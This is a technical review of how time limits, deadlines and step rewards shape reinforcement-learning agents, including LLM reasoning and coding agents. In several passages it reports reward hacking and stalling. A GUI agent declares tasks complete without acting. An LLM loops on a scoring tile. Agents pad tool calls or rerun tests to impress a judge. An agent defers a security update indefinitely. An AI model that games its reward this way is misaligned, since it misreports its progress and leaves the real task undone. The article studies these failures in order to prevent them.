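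This kind of machine needs no clocks because, with an exponential distribution, the time an action has already taken gives no information about how much longer it will take. The combined state therefore consists of the environment and machine states alone. The vehicle's 121 grid squares and 3 machine states make only 363 combinations.

But a continuous-time reward machine has no guards, so it cannot express "within 12 minutes". Time affects the return only through discounting and rewards per unit of time, which can favour the option less likely to meet the deadline. Suppose one route has a single crossing that takes 10 minutes on average, and another has ten crossings that take 1 minute each on average. With a discount rate of α = 0.1 per minute, a reward on arrival keeps an average of 50 per cent of its value on the first route and 39 per cent on the second, so the agent takes the first.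 However, the first route meets a 12-minute deadline with probability 0.70, and the second with probability 0.76. Discounting favours the first route because its duration varies more, and the gain from very early arrivals outweighs the loss from very late ones.

Falah and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. Counterfactual experiences consistently improved learning, even when the agent had to estimate the rates from samples. In a task where a fire engine had to clear the way for a car, every method did poorly without reward shaping. Shaping helped less in a version where both vehicles moved at once.

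### Rewards from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies time-bounded formulas to numerical measurements such as distance or speed. Suppose a boat must come within 10 metres of a dock in the next 5 minutes. Its robustness score is 10 minus the smallest distance in metres between the boat and the dock during that time. A closest approach of 4 metres scores 6, and one of 30 metres scores −20. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that the size of the score reflects how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula.

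This score gives the agent feedback even when it fails, because missing by 20 metres scores higher than missing by 200. But it measures distance from the target, not lateness. Reaching the same closest distance in minute 1 or minute 5 earns the same score, and a boat that docks in minute 6 gets no credit for arriving.

| | Timed reward machine | Continuous-time reward machine | STL robustness reward |
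|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deadlines and windows | Yes, through guards | No | Yes, through time intervals |
| A chosen value for late results | Yes | Only through discounting and rewards per unit of time | No |
| Credit for coming close to a numerical target | If the designer adds it | If the designer adds it | Built in |
| Extra information in the agent's input | Machine state and clocks | Machine state | Relevant history |

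Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, reject average robustness as the training objective because a few very good runs can keep the average high despite frequent failures. For example, a policy that scores 10 in 30 per cent of runs and fails with −1 in the rest averages 2.3, more than a policy that always succeeds with 0.5.

Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the formula into an automaton that can have several active copies, each with its own clock. For "answer every request within 5 seconds", each request can start a new copy with its clock at 0, and the run passes only if every copy does. The agent's input includes the active copies and their clock readings in place of the full history. Any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In simulated experiments, their agents satisfied long formulas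 more often than agents trained on robustness scores.

A designer can also combine the two formalisms. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas as the events that move an ordinary reward machine between states. They tested this on a 12-by-12 grid where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Over five training runs, their agents averaged 27 steps per episode, compared with 926 for agents trained on the environment's standard reward. The improvement may come mostly from rewarding progress in stages, since the task has no tight deadline.

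*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) makes STL tasks easier to learn by replacing time windows with specific times. If an agent must visit places A and B at any time within 160 steps, TGPO might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The agent sees the time and its progress, and earns rewards for approaching the current goal and reaching it on schedule. TGPO tries different schedules and uses the agent's estimates of future reward to pick a promising one. Across five simulated environments, TGPO raised the average success rate by 31.6 per cent over the best competing method. It does not handle either/or requirements or repeated "eventually" requirements, so it cannot train an agent to answer every request within 5 seconds.

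## Showing the agent the clock and handling time limits in training

A timed reward can guide an agent only if the agent's input includes the time. The agent also needs the right rule for learning from the last step of an episode. Pardo and colleagues showed in 2018 that the right rule depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only a convenience for training.

### Two update rules

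Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a value function V, which estimates the return an agent can still expect from each state. Suppose the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r. The algorithm then moves V(s) towards a target, usually r + γV(s′). Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. When an episode stops, the algorithm must either include γV(s′) in the target as usual or leave it out.

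If the time limit is part of the task, nothing after it counts, and the value of a state depends on the number of steps remaining, n. The target for V(s, n) is

- r, if the episode ends through success, failure or the time limit;
- r + γV(s′, n − 1), otherwise.

If the limit is only a convenience, the task would have continued after the cut-off. The target for V(s) is then

- r, if the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls over;
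- r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit.

Pardo and colleagues call the second rule partial-episode bootstrapping. Suppose a robot could walk forever and earns 1 point per step, with γ = 0.99. Every state then has a value of 100 points. At the cut-off, partial-episode bootstrapping gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate stays correct. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as the end of the task gives a target of 1 for the same state.

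Both rules can apply to the same training run. If a result loses value gradually after step 100 and the software stops every episode at step 150, the agent's input should include the time relative to step 100, and the algorithm should bootstrap at step 150.

### State aliasing

State aliasing occurs when situations that require different actions look identical to the agent. This happened in Braun's three-step problem, where the agent could not see how much time was left.

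The agent's own behaviour makes the confusion worse. If it stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, episodes seem to end there with probability 1/T per step, but if it always leaves at once, they never seem to end there. The targets for that state therefore change whenever the policy changes.

Pardo and colleagues' three small problems show what an agent loses without a clock.

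| Problem | Rewards | With a clock | Without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Moment | 1 for jumping into a trap, −1 for each later step | Jumps on the last step | Never jumps |
| Two-Goal Gridworld | 50 or 20 for reaching a goal, −1 per move, three steps in total | Goes to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put | Always heads for the nearest goal |
| Queue of Cars | 1 for reaching the exit | Adapts its risks to its position and the remaining time | Adapts its risks only to its position |

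In a ten-step version of Last Moment, jumping on the last step earns 1 point, but jumping on the first loses 8. An agent that cannot tell these steps apart does best by staying put, which earns nothing.

In Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent without a clock learns that a cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49. For cells further away, the algorithm bootstraps about two-thirds of the time, because one step in three is the last. Pardo and colleagues' formula for these cells is

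V(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 × V of the best neighbour) + ⅓(−1).

A cell two moves from the goal is then worth about 31, even when only one step remains and moving can only lose a point. By the same formula, a cell four moves away would be worth about 12, although the agent cannot reach the goal from there in a three-step episode.

In Queue of Cars, an agent that always overtakes risks a collision at every attempt, so its probability of reaching the exit is at most (0.8/0.9)⁹ = 0.35, however much time it has. An agent that always queues will almost surely get there eventually, but needs 18 steps on average. With only nine steps, the overtaking agent succeeds 13 per cent of the time and the queuing agent 0.2 per cent. The agents that Pardo and colleagues trained without a clock settled on different compromises depending on the random seed.

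### The robot experiments

Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 simulated-robot tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave the time-aware version the remaining time, scaled from −1 to 1, as an extra input. The extra input significantly improved performance and stability.

On some walking tasks with γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock performed similarly at first, but then those without a clock stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, more of their episodes reached the time limit, so they received inconsistent returns from states that looked alike. With γ = 1, the performance of agents without a clock often collapsed. The hopping robot that stood still to collect its survival bonus was one of these agents.

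Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train a robot to keep hopping instead of diving at the end of its time. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. (They give 200 steps in their introduction but 300 in their description of the experiment.) Ordinary PPO did much worse, even with training episodes of 1,000 steps.

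Partial-episode bootstrapping also helped an algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of past experience. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, a larger buffer made learning much worse when the algorithm treated cut-offs as endings. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, buffer size made almost no difference. The agent's policy affects which states it is in when episodes are cut off, so cut-offs stored as endings become misleading as the policy changes.

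The method relies on a good estimate of the return after the cut-off. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never visit the later states, leaving no data on which to base the estimate. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past the nominal limit, so the estimates for earlier steps miss less of the return. With rewards of at most 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps reduce the missing part to less than 1 point.

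Agents without a clock often still perform reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, a low discount factor may hide the conflict, or something else in the input, such as the distance travelled, may indicate the time.

### What a clock costs

If an agent stores its estimates in a table, adding a clock multiplies the number of entries by the number of possible values for the remaining time. Braun's hardest Frozen Lake task has 25 squares, 8 directions of movement and 4 stages, because the agent must collect three ropes in order before reaching its friend. The table therefore has 800 entries without a clock and 12,000 with a 15-step deadline. A neural network needs only one more input for the clock, but it still has to learn how the best action changes with the remaining time.

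A method that Braun traces to a 1997 paper by Daishi Harada reduces the amount of experience needed. If a move from s to s′ is equally likely at any time, one experience of it is valid for every amount of remaining time. With no discounting, the algorithm can update all 15 estimates Q(s, a, n) towards

r + max Q(s′, a′, n − 1),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the target is just r when n is 1. Roy and colleagues' counterfactual imagining uses the same idea for clock readings.

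Braun also reused each experience for all four stages, making 60 updates per step. This version needed the least experience to learn the three-rope task, closely followed by one that reused experience only across time. Ordinary Q-learning with a clock needed about 500,000 steps of experience before its policy earned any reward. However, it needed fewer updates to begin earning rewards, so Braun's method saves experience rather than computation. The method is therefore most useful when trials are expensive, as with a physical robot.

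Reuse across time, like counterfactual imagining, fails if the environment itself changes with time. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning can do this, but PPO cannot without modification.

### Termination and truncation in current software

Older versions of Gym, a widely used library of training environments, returned a single "done" signal when an episode stopped. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs ignored it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that, of the top four search results for a deep Q-learning tutorial in July 2022, only one handled time limits correctly.

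Version 0.26 of Gym and all versions of its successor, Gymnasium, return two signals instead. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as

reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of the next state.

The maintainers rejected backward-compatible designs because old programs would have kept ignoring the difference without raising an error.

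Under these definitions, a deadline that is part of the task causes termination. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, code that adds a time limit to any environment, always reports truncation. A designer who uses it to impose a real deadline will therefore train an agent to expect rewards after the deadline. The environment should instead report termination itself and include the remaining time in its observations. Another wrapper adds the current step number to the observations, which is enough only if the limit never changes.

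Training programs also collect experience in batches, which can end mid-episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations, handles this case separately from termination and truncation. After a truncated episode, the next entry in the batch belongs to a new episode, so the program has to supply the value of the old episode's final state. Otherwise, a robot about to fall could get credit for the new episode's start.

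### Answers cut off at a length limit

Developers face a similar choice when they train language models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answer in each. An attempt cut off at the token limit usually has no final answer to check.

Many developers use GRPO, which has no value function and so can't use partial-episode bootstrapping. GRPO instead compares the answers in a group. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

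Suppose a group has one correct answer worth 1, one wrong answer worth −1, and two cut-off answers. The developer can score the cut-off answers as failures or mask them, which means leaving them out of training.

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked, and left out of the average | +1 | −1 | 0 |

**Scoring cut-off answers as failures** turns the limit into a firm deadline. The model learns to finish in time, but also to avoid long reasoning even when it is sound. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit cut off about a tenth of answers at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted.

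Some developers deliberately use length limits in training to shorten a model's reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to correct answers within a length threshold. ThinkPrune, described in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), lowers the threshold in stages from 4,096 tokens to 2,048. But tight limits make the rewards noisier. *DLER* (2025) found that the average variance of rewards for the same problem rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.4 with a limit of 4,000. This biased GRPO's advantage estimates and reduced accuracy, which recovered when the developers normalised rewards across the whole batch.

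**Masking** protects long reasoning from an undeserved penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 30 to 36 per cent by masking cut-off answers that had previously been penalised. But as the table shows, masking also makes running out of space better than finishing with a wrong answer, which gives an unsure model a reason to keep writing.

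Several results fit this incentive. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off 40 per cent of answers. Masking the cut-off answers slowed the fall in answer length. One version of masking increased the share of cut-off answers while accuracy on finished answers kept rising, so a developer who looked only at finished answers would have missed the problem. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), more masking made a coding model's outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Performance peaked sooner, but at a lower level than with less masking. The developers therefore masked only some cut-off answers, excluding those that were wrong or repetitive.

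Masking can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers were long enough to hit the limit. Masking discarded most of the batch, and the few answers left in each group had the same reward, so learning stalled with no sign of it in the training loss. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

The best way to handle answers that exceed the limit seems to depend on why they are too long. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four token limits. At 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 30 per cent of answers, masking clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had nearly disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward did better, scoring 48.0 per cent against 45.1 on one version of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark. The difference on AIME 2024 was 1.2 points, which could be noise,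 since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

The negative reward kept its advantage on LiveCodeBench when both models could use 64,000 tokens. This contradicts a suggestion by Agentica and Together AI, which developed DeepCoder, that masking helps a model use more tokens than it had in training. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives a likely reason for the change at longer limits, which is that the answers masking removes there are mostly unproductive, and some repeat themselves without ever stopping. Reaching a long limit is better evidence that something has gone wrong than reaching a short one, which cuts off many good answers.

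**A gradual penalty** warns the model before it reaches the limit. Yu and colleagues subtract nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then increase the penalty linearly to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. For an answer of length L between those points, the penalty is

(L − 16,384)/4,096.

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 per cent, but the model already had masking and another improvement by then, so we can't tell from the two gains whether masking or the penalty is better.

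The gradual penalty can make giving up worthwhile. Suppose a model has used 16,384 tokens and could finish now with a wrong answer, scoring −1. If it continues to the limit, it scores 0 for a correct answer and −2 for a cut-off one. Continuing is better only if the model has more than a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If there were no length penalty and a cut-off answer scored −1, any chance of success would make continuing worthwhile.

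### Half credit for coding agents

A coding agent may have solved its task before it runs out of time, and its changes to the code remain after the run ends. *SWE-Master* (2026) therefore tests the code when a run reaches its limit on time, tokens or turns, and gives half the usual reward if the code works. During training, the environment also shows the agent how many steps remain after every turn.

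*DeepSWE Preview* describes an earlier agent whose training instead masked runs that reached a limit. When SWE-Master's developers tried this, rewards fell steadily and training collapsed. They attribute the difference to their agent's earlier training on long tasks and to DeepSWE's simpler training data. Their comparison changed both the mask and the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

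Half credit gives the agent a reason to finish before the limit, but no reason to finish long before it. In tests with a 150-turn limit, SWE-Master's runs clustered between 120 and 140 turns, later than before reinforcement learning. The agent spent many of the extra turns running tests and editing code, and it solved more tasks, so the longer runs were at least partly useful.

*FrogNano* (2026) also gives 0.5 points to a run that solves the task but reaches a limit. A run that finishes successfully earns 1 point, minus α ln(n/N) if the number of tokens it uses, n, exceeds a free allowance, N. With α = 0.25, a successful run that uses more than 7.4 times its allowance earns less than 0.5 points, so the agent would do better to let the limit stop it. A designer can prevent this by capping the length penalty at the penalty for being cut off.

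### Diagnosing problems with time limits

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the same risks with 5 steps left as with 500 | The remaining time is missing from its input | Hold the state fixed, change only the remaining time, and compare actions |
| A robot meant to run indefinitely dives or falls near the limit | The algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the task | Run it with a limit ten times as long |
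| The agent pursues goals it cannot reach before a real deadline | The algorithm bootstraps past the deadline, or the agent has no clock | Check the estimated values with one step left |
| Learning stalls once most episodes reach the limit | Identical-looking states have conflicting targets | Plot estimated value against remaining time |
| A larger experience buffer makes learning worse | The buffer stores cut-offs as endings | Bootstrap at the cut-offs and compare buffer sizes again |
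| The agent fails when the deadline changes | Its input contains elapsed time instead of remaining time | Vary the deadline while holding elapsed time fixed |
| Answers grow towards the length limit | Masking has removed the cost of being cut off | Track the share of cut-off answers and accuracy over all answers |
| Reward stays flat, with nothing unusual in the loss | Masking discards most of the batch | Count the unmasked answers in each group and check whether their rewards differ |
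| Answers get shorter and accuracy on hard problems falls | The limit penalises sound but long reasoning | Let a sample of cut-off answers continue and count how many become correct |

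## Removing rewards for stalling

Correct handling of time limits does not help if the reward itself pays the agent for letting time pass. To check for this, a designer needs the reward c for each step before completion, the completion reward B, and the discount factor γ. An agent that finishes now earns B. If it waits one step and then finishes, it earns c + γB. Waiting is therefore better whenever

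c > (1 − γ)B.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step until it completes the task, completion is worth 10, and γ is 0.95. The threshold is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so another step of waiting pays. It pays just as well at the next step, because nothing has changed. Finishing after n steps of waiting is worth

20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ,

which is 10 for finishing at once, 14.0 after 10 steps and 19.2 after 50. Never finishing is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The designer can raise the completion reward above 20 or cut the step reward below 0.5. Without discounting the threshold is 0, so any positive step reward makes waiting pay for as long as the agent can still finish later.

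Designers add some step rewards on purpose, such as the survival bonus that kept the hopping robot standing still. Other rewards have the same effect by accident. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a simulated inspection robot earned points at every step for facing its target, so it faced the target and stayed there. A reward term for movement helped get it moving again.

An older example is a program that a hobbyist built in 2013 to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of human play to find memory locations whose values tended to rise, then searched for button presses that made them rise further. Some of those locations held frame counters or the position in the music, which advance whatever the player does. The program played Tetris badly, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed.

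### Postponing a cost

An agent can also benefit from waiting when waiting earns no reward, because discounting shrinks future penalties. Suppose an agent has to take a server offline for a security update and loses 10 points for doing so. With γ = 0.95, the penalty for updating 20 steps from now is discounted to 10 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 points. Each further step of delay reduces it by another 5 per cent, so the agent never does the update if nothing forces it to.

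With a deadline at step 20, the agent updates the server at step 20 and no sooner, provided that missing the deadline is worse than the 10-point loss from updating. If the penalty for a miss arrives one step later, it has to be more than 10/0.95, or about 10.5 points. A designer who wants the update earlier can subtract points for each step the server runs without it. Delaying by one step saves the agent at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so any per-step penalty above that makes it update at once.

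Whether the delay is a fault depends on what γ stands for. If there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that the owner will retire the server, then waiting 20 steps gives a 64 per cent chance that nobody will need the update, and the agent is right to wait. If γ is below 1 only because the training method works better that way, waiting doesn't really save anything.

### Step penalties that reward failure

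A penalty for every step removes the incentive to stall but can create an incentive to fail. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for completing a task that takes 20 steps. Without discounting, it scores −10 if it finishes, but only −1 if it crashes on the first step and ends the episode. A crash penalty would have to exceed 9 points to make finishing the better option.

The problem arises because ending the run counts as 0, which is better than negative rewards but worse than positive ones. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the agent's preferences if all runs have the same length, but it can reverse them if the agent can end the run. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes reward perfectly. If all rewards are negative and some action is certain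 to cause death (the end of the run), the agent takes such an action. If rewards are between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome.

Something similar probably happened to a simulated robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). The arm had to reach a goal without touching pillars, and at every step it lost points for time and for its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy without an extra safety term ended up colliding in every episode. The researchers then let episodes continue after collisions. Under their final settings, the arm loses 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 points per step for time. If a collision still ended the episode, the arm would lose no more points by colliding than by standing still for four steps, even before counting the distance penalty.

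### When the agent learns its reward from demonstrations

In imitation learning, nobody chooses the step reward directly, but its sign matters just as much. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that train two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from an expert's demonstration, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus, while another, log D, is never positive and works as a step penalty. Methods using either reward implicitly give 0 for everything after the episode ends.

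Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Half of the moves in both policies are from 1 to 2, so a fully trained discriminator gives that move D = 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the looping policy's, so D = 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.30 and 0.48, and the move back to state 1 earns nothing because the expert never makes it. At γ = 0.99, the two returns are

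- expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77
- loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 = 1.06

The imitator therefore does better by going round the loop than by copying the expert. With these rewards, copying the expert is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the rewards are mostly negative, because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so agents often learned to end the episode quickly.

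The remedy is to learn a reward for the time after the end as well. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and they mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognize it. If the expert finishes and the agent does not, the discriminator learns that being in the absorbing state is typical of experts. Finishing then earns

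r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ)

instead of the first term alone. They train on repeated absorbing-state steps because computing this sum directly was much less stable.

One test of the fix used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block against another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing state, it soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

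In their test on the hopping robot, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent learned nothing from the expert and earned a constant positive reward for each step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. On a benchmark that rewards survival, a good score may therefore come from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

### Activity without progress

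A language-model agent usually stalls by taking harmless actions that make no progress, rather than by doing nothing. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) lists such loops as one of two recurring failures in long tasks, along with invalid actions.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in which a model was trained to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One version of the reward counted only how many of the required tool calls the model made, with no penalty for extra calls and no reward for answering. The model made 18.33 calls per question, where the reference solutions needed 3.15, and half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97 per cent of episodes it ran out of calls without giving an answer. When the reward also included the share of calls that were necessary, the model made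 about 3 calls and always finished. One of the rewards that achieved this still ignored the answer, so removing the gain from extra calls was enough. Identifying the necessary calls requires a reference solution, which many tasks lack.

Loops can also appear when the reward favours finishing. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in Boat Race, a small grid where an agent earns points for entering arrow tiles and is supposed to do laps. In one 50-step run, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single tile after step 36, and continued even after its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. Its average reward was 9.4, compared with 24.1 for a Qwen model that completed laps. The prompt did not explain the goal or the rewards, so GPT-5-mini may have just repeated the first way of earning points it found, and a better reward function might not have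 stopped it.

### What each remedy leaves open

The simplest remedy is to reward only completion. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a language-model agent 1 point if it fully resolves the user's request and 0 otherwise, so activity alone earns nothing. But this kind of reward can make learning slow. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports earlier work in which learning time could grow exponentially with the number of states under a completion reward, but at most with the square of that number under a step penalty. Until the first success, a completion reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, while a step penalty makes it prefer actions it has not tried.

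Rewarding completion also requires checking that the task is complete. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent that navigated screens could either click or declare the task complete, and most of the reward depended on its final turn. The agent learned to declare the task complete without clicking. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly.

Potential-based shaping is safe only if the potential φ is 0 wherever the run really ends. Otherwise, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, a run that stops after H steps keeps an extra γᴴφ(last state), which can reward stalling. Suppose completion earns 5 points, and the potential is 0 at the start and at the goal but 10 on the square beside the goal. Without discounting, an agent that waits on that square until the time limit keeps 10 points, whereas finishing earns 5.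 Setting the potential to 0 at the limit reduces the value of waiting to 0. If the limit is only a training convenience, the algorithm should leave the potential unchanged and bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state, which shaping lowers by exactly φ, so it cancels the extra term.

A correct potential can look wrong in the logs. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.95. An agent that stands still at distance 10 earns 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5 points per step, which resembles a survival bonus. Over an endless run, these discounted rewards add up to 10, the same total shaping reward that an agent collects by walking to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that single steps in a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards even though shaping gives no policy an overall advantage.

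Shaping preserves the best policy, so if stalling is optimal under the original reward, it remains optimal under the shaped one. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the goal is the only source of reward and the potential is 0 at the end, all runs that miss the goal have the same return. An agent that almost reaches the goal therefore gets no more reward than one that never moves.

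Penalizing idle time can backfire. *RLVP* (2026) warns against penalizing an "unproductive step", because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. In its experiments with language-model agents, training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero on every random seed, so the agent also needs a reward for the outcome. *S1-VL* (2026) describes the same problem in an image-reasoning model that stopped using tools because its efficiency score was perfect when it made no tool calls. Its developers changed the score to 0 for no calls, full marks for one and less for each additional call, and added a bonus for using any tool. This restored tool use, but it also rewards making one call on a question that needs none.

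A narrower penalty applies only to recognizable filler. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses coding agents that could rerun the same test command several times to convince a judge that they were fixing and retrying. A program checks each step for immediate repetition and for commands that do nothing, and deducts a point when it finds either. The program never awards points, so an agent cannot use the checks to raise its score, but it can still look for filler that the rules do not cover.

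Rewarding activity can encourage an agent to take unnecessary steps. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 point for success, −1 for failure, and 0.1 points per tool call, up to a maximum of 1. No failed run can outscore a successful one, but an agent that could succeed with two calls earns 0.8 more points by making ten. *OpenReward* (2025) gives its tool-use bonus only when the final judgement is correct. Without that condition the model searched too much, and with no bonus it searched too little.

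A deadline limits how long an agent can stall but does not remove its reason to stall. Suppose that, for the agent that earns 1 point per step and 10 for completion, both rewards stop at step 20. Finishing at once is worth 10, never finishing is worth 12.8, and finishing at the last moment is worth 16.4. The agent therefore waits until the last moment, when any delay makes it late. If the step reward continues after the deadline, never finishing is worth 20 and the deadline has no effect. The deadline also has no effect if the agent can stop the clock, as players in timed games can.

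The designer can also penalize work left unfinished at the time limit. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians lose points for the energy they use. A pedestrian that has not arrived by the time limit also loses points for the energy it would have used to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the best speed. Standing still therefore does not reduce the total penalty for walking, except perhaps where obstacles make the real route longer than the straight line.

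### When waiting is right

A remedy for stalling should not penalize waiting in tasks where waiting earns more. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives language models a version of the marshmallow test. An agent earns 1 point for eating at any time and 2 for waiting until the final minute. Without discounting, it should wait. A penalty of 0.1 points per idle step would cancel the gain from a ten-step wait. Discounting at γ = 0.95 per step would instead make waiting worthwhile only if the end is at most 13 steps away.

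The Nintendo program also used the pause button well in Bubble Bobble. When its character was in danger, it paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. A ban on pausing would have fixed its Tetris play but also prevented this useful pause.

Doing nothing is also right when acting is too dangerous. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published reward functions, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned the higher return. Under all nine functions, that crash rate was at least as high as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. A realistic crash penalty, however, may teach an untrained agent never to move. To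 avoid this, the paper suggests starting from a competent policy or gradually raising the penalty to its full value as the driving improves.

### The do-nothing audit

The same comparison works for any timed objective and needs only arithmetic. Before training, the designer calculates the return of the best policy that finishes the task and the return of doing nothing. It also helps to include a policy that finishes at the last moment and one that fails immediately. The designer should use the discount factor and time limit from training, then repeat the comparison with γ = 1, since discounting can hide a problem.

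The table shows the returns for a task that takes 10 steps, with γ = 0.95 and a real time limit of 100 steps. Completing the task earns 10 points, and failing ends the run after one step. The highest return is in bold.

| Other rewards | Finish after 10 steps | Finish after 100 | Do nothing | Fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step | 14.0 | **19.9** | **19.9** | 1.0 |
| None | **6.0** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
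| −1 per step | −2.0 | −19.8 | −19.9 | **−1.0** |
| −1 per step, −5 for failure | **−2.0** | −19.8 | −19.9 | −5.8 |
| −0.2 per step | **4.4** | −3.9 | −4.0 | −0.2 |

With the survival bonus, finishing at the limit earns only 0.06 points more than doing nothing, so the agent has almost no reason to finish. Without a failure penalty, a step penalty is safe here only if it is below about 0.85 points.

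These figures assume that the agent can finish whenever it tries, which is rarely true early in training. In the last row, if an unsuccessful attempt also ends after 10 steps, an agent that succeeds in fewer than 23 per cent of its attempts gets more reward by failing at once. It may learn to do that and never become good enough to discover that finishing gives more reward. The designer should therefore repeat the audit using the untrained agent's success rate.

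If an agent earns the most reward by doing nothing, the designer has to decide whether that is the right behavior. A car should stay parked in a blizzard, but an agent with a routine report to write should write it. A small bonus for activity can discourage stalling without making aimless activity worth more than finishing the task. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives a walking robot 0.02 points per step for moving forward, so that it does not stand still to avoid the penalty for hitting walls. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, so without discounting, the robot would have to wander for 5,000 steps to earn as much from the bonus.

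An algorithm can end an episode too early or too late even when the reward is correct. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny tests for this, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns 1 point in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, and a bias towards continuing has the opposite effect.

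The audit would not have caught GPT-5-mini's loop in Boat Race either, because laps earned more than the loop. To catch a loop like that, the designer has to measure how many finished runs reach the time limit without a result and how many of their actions repeat earlier ones.

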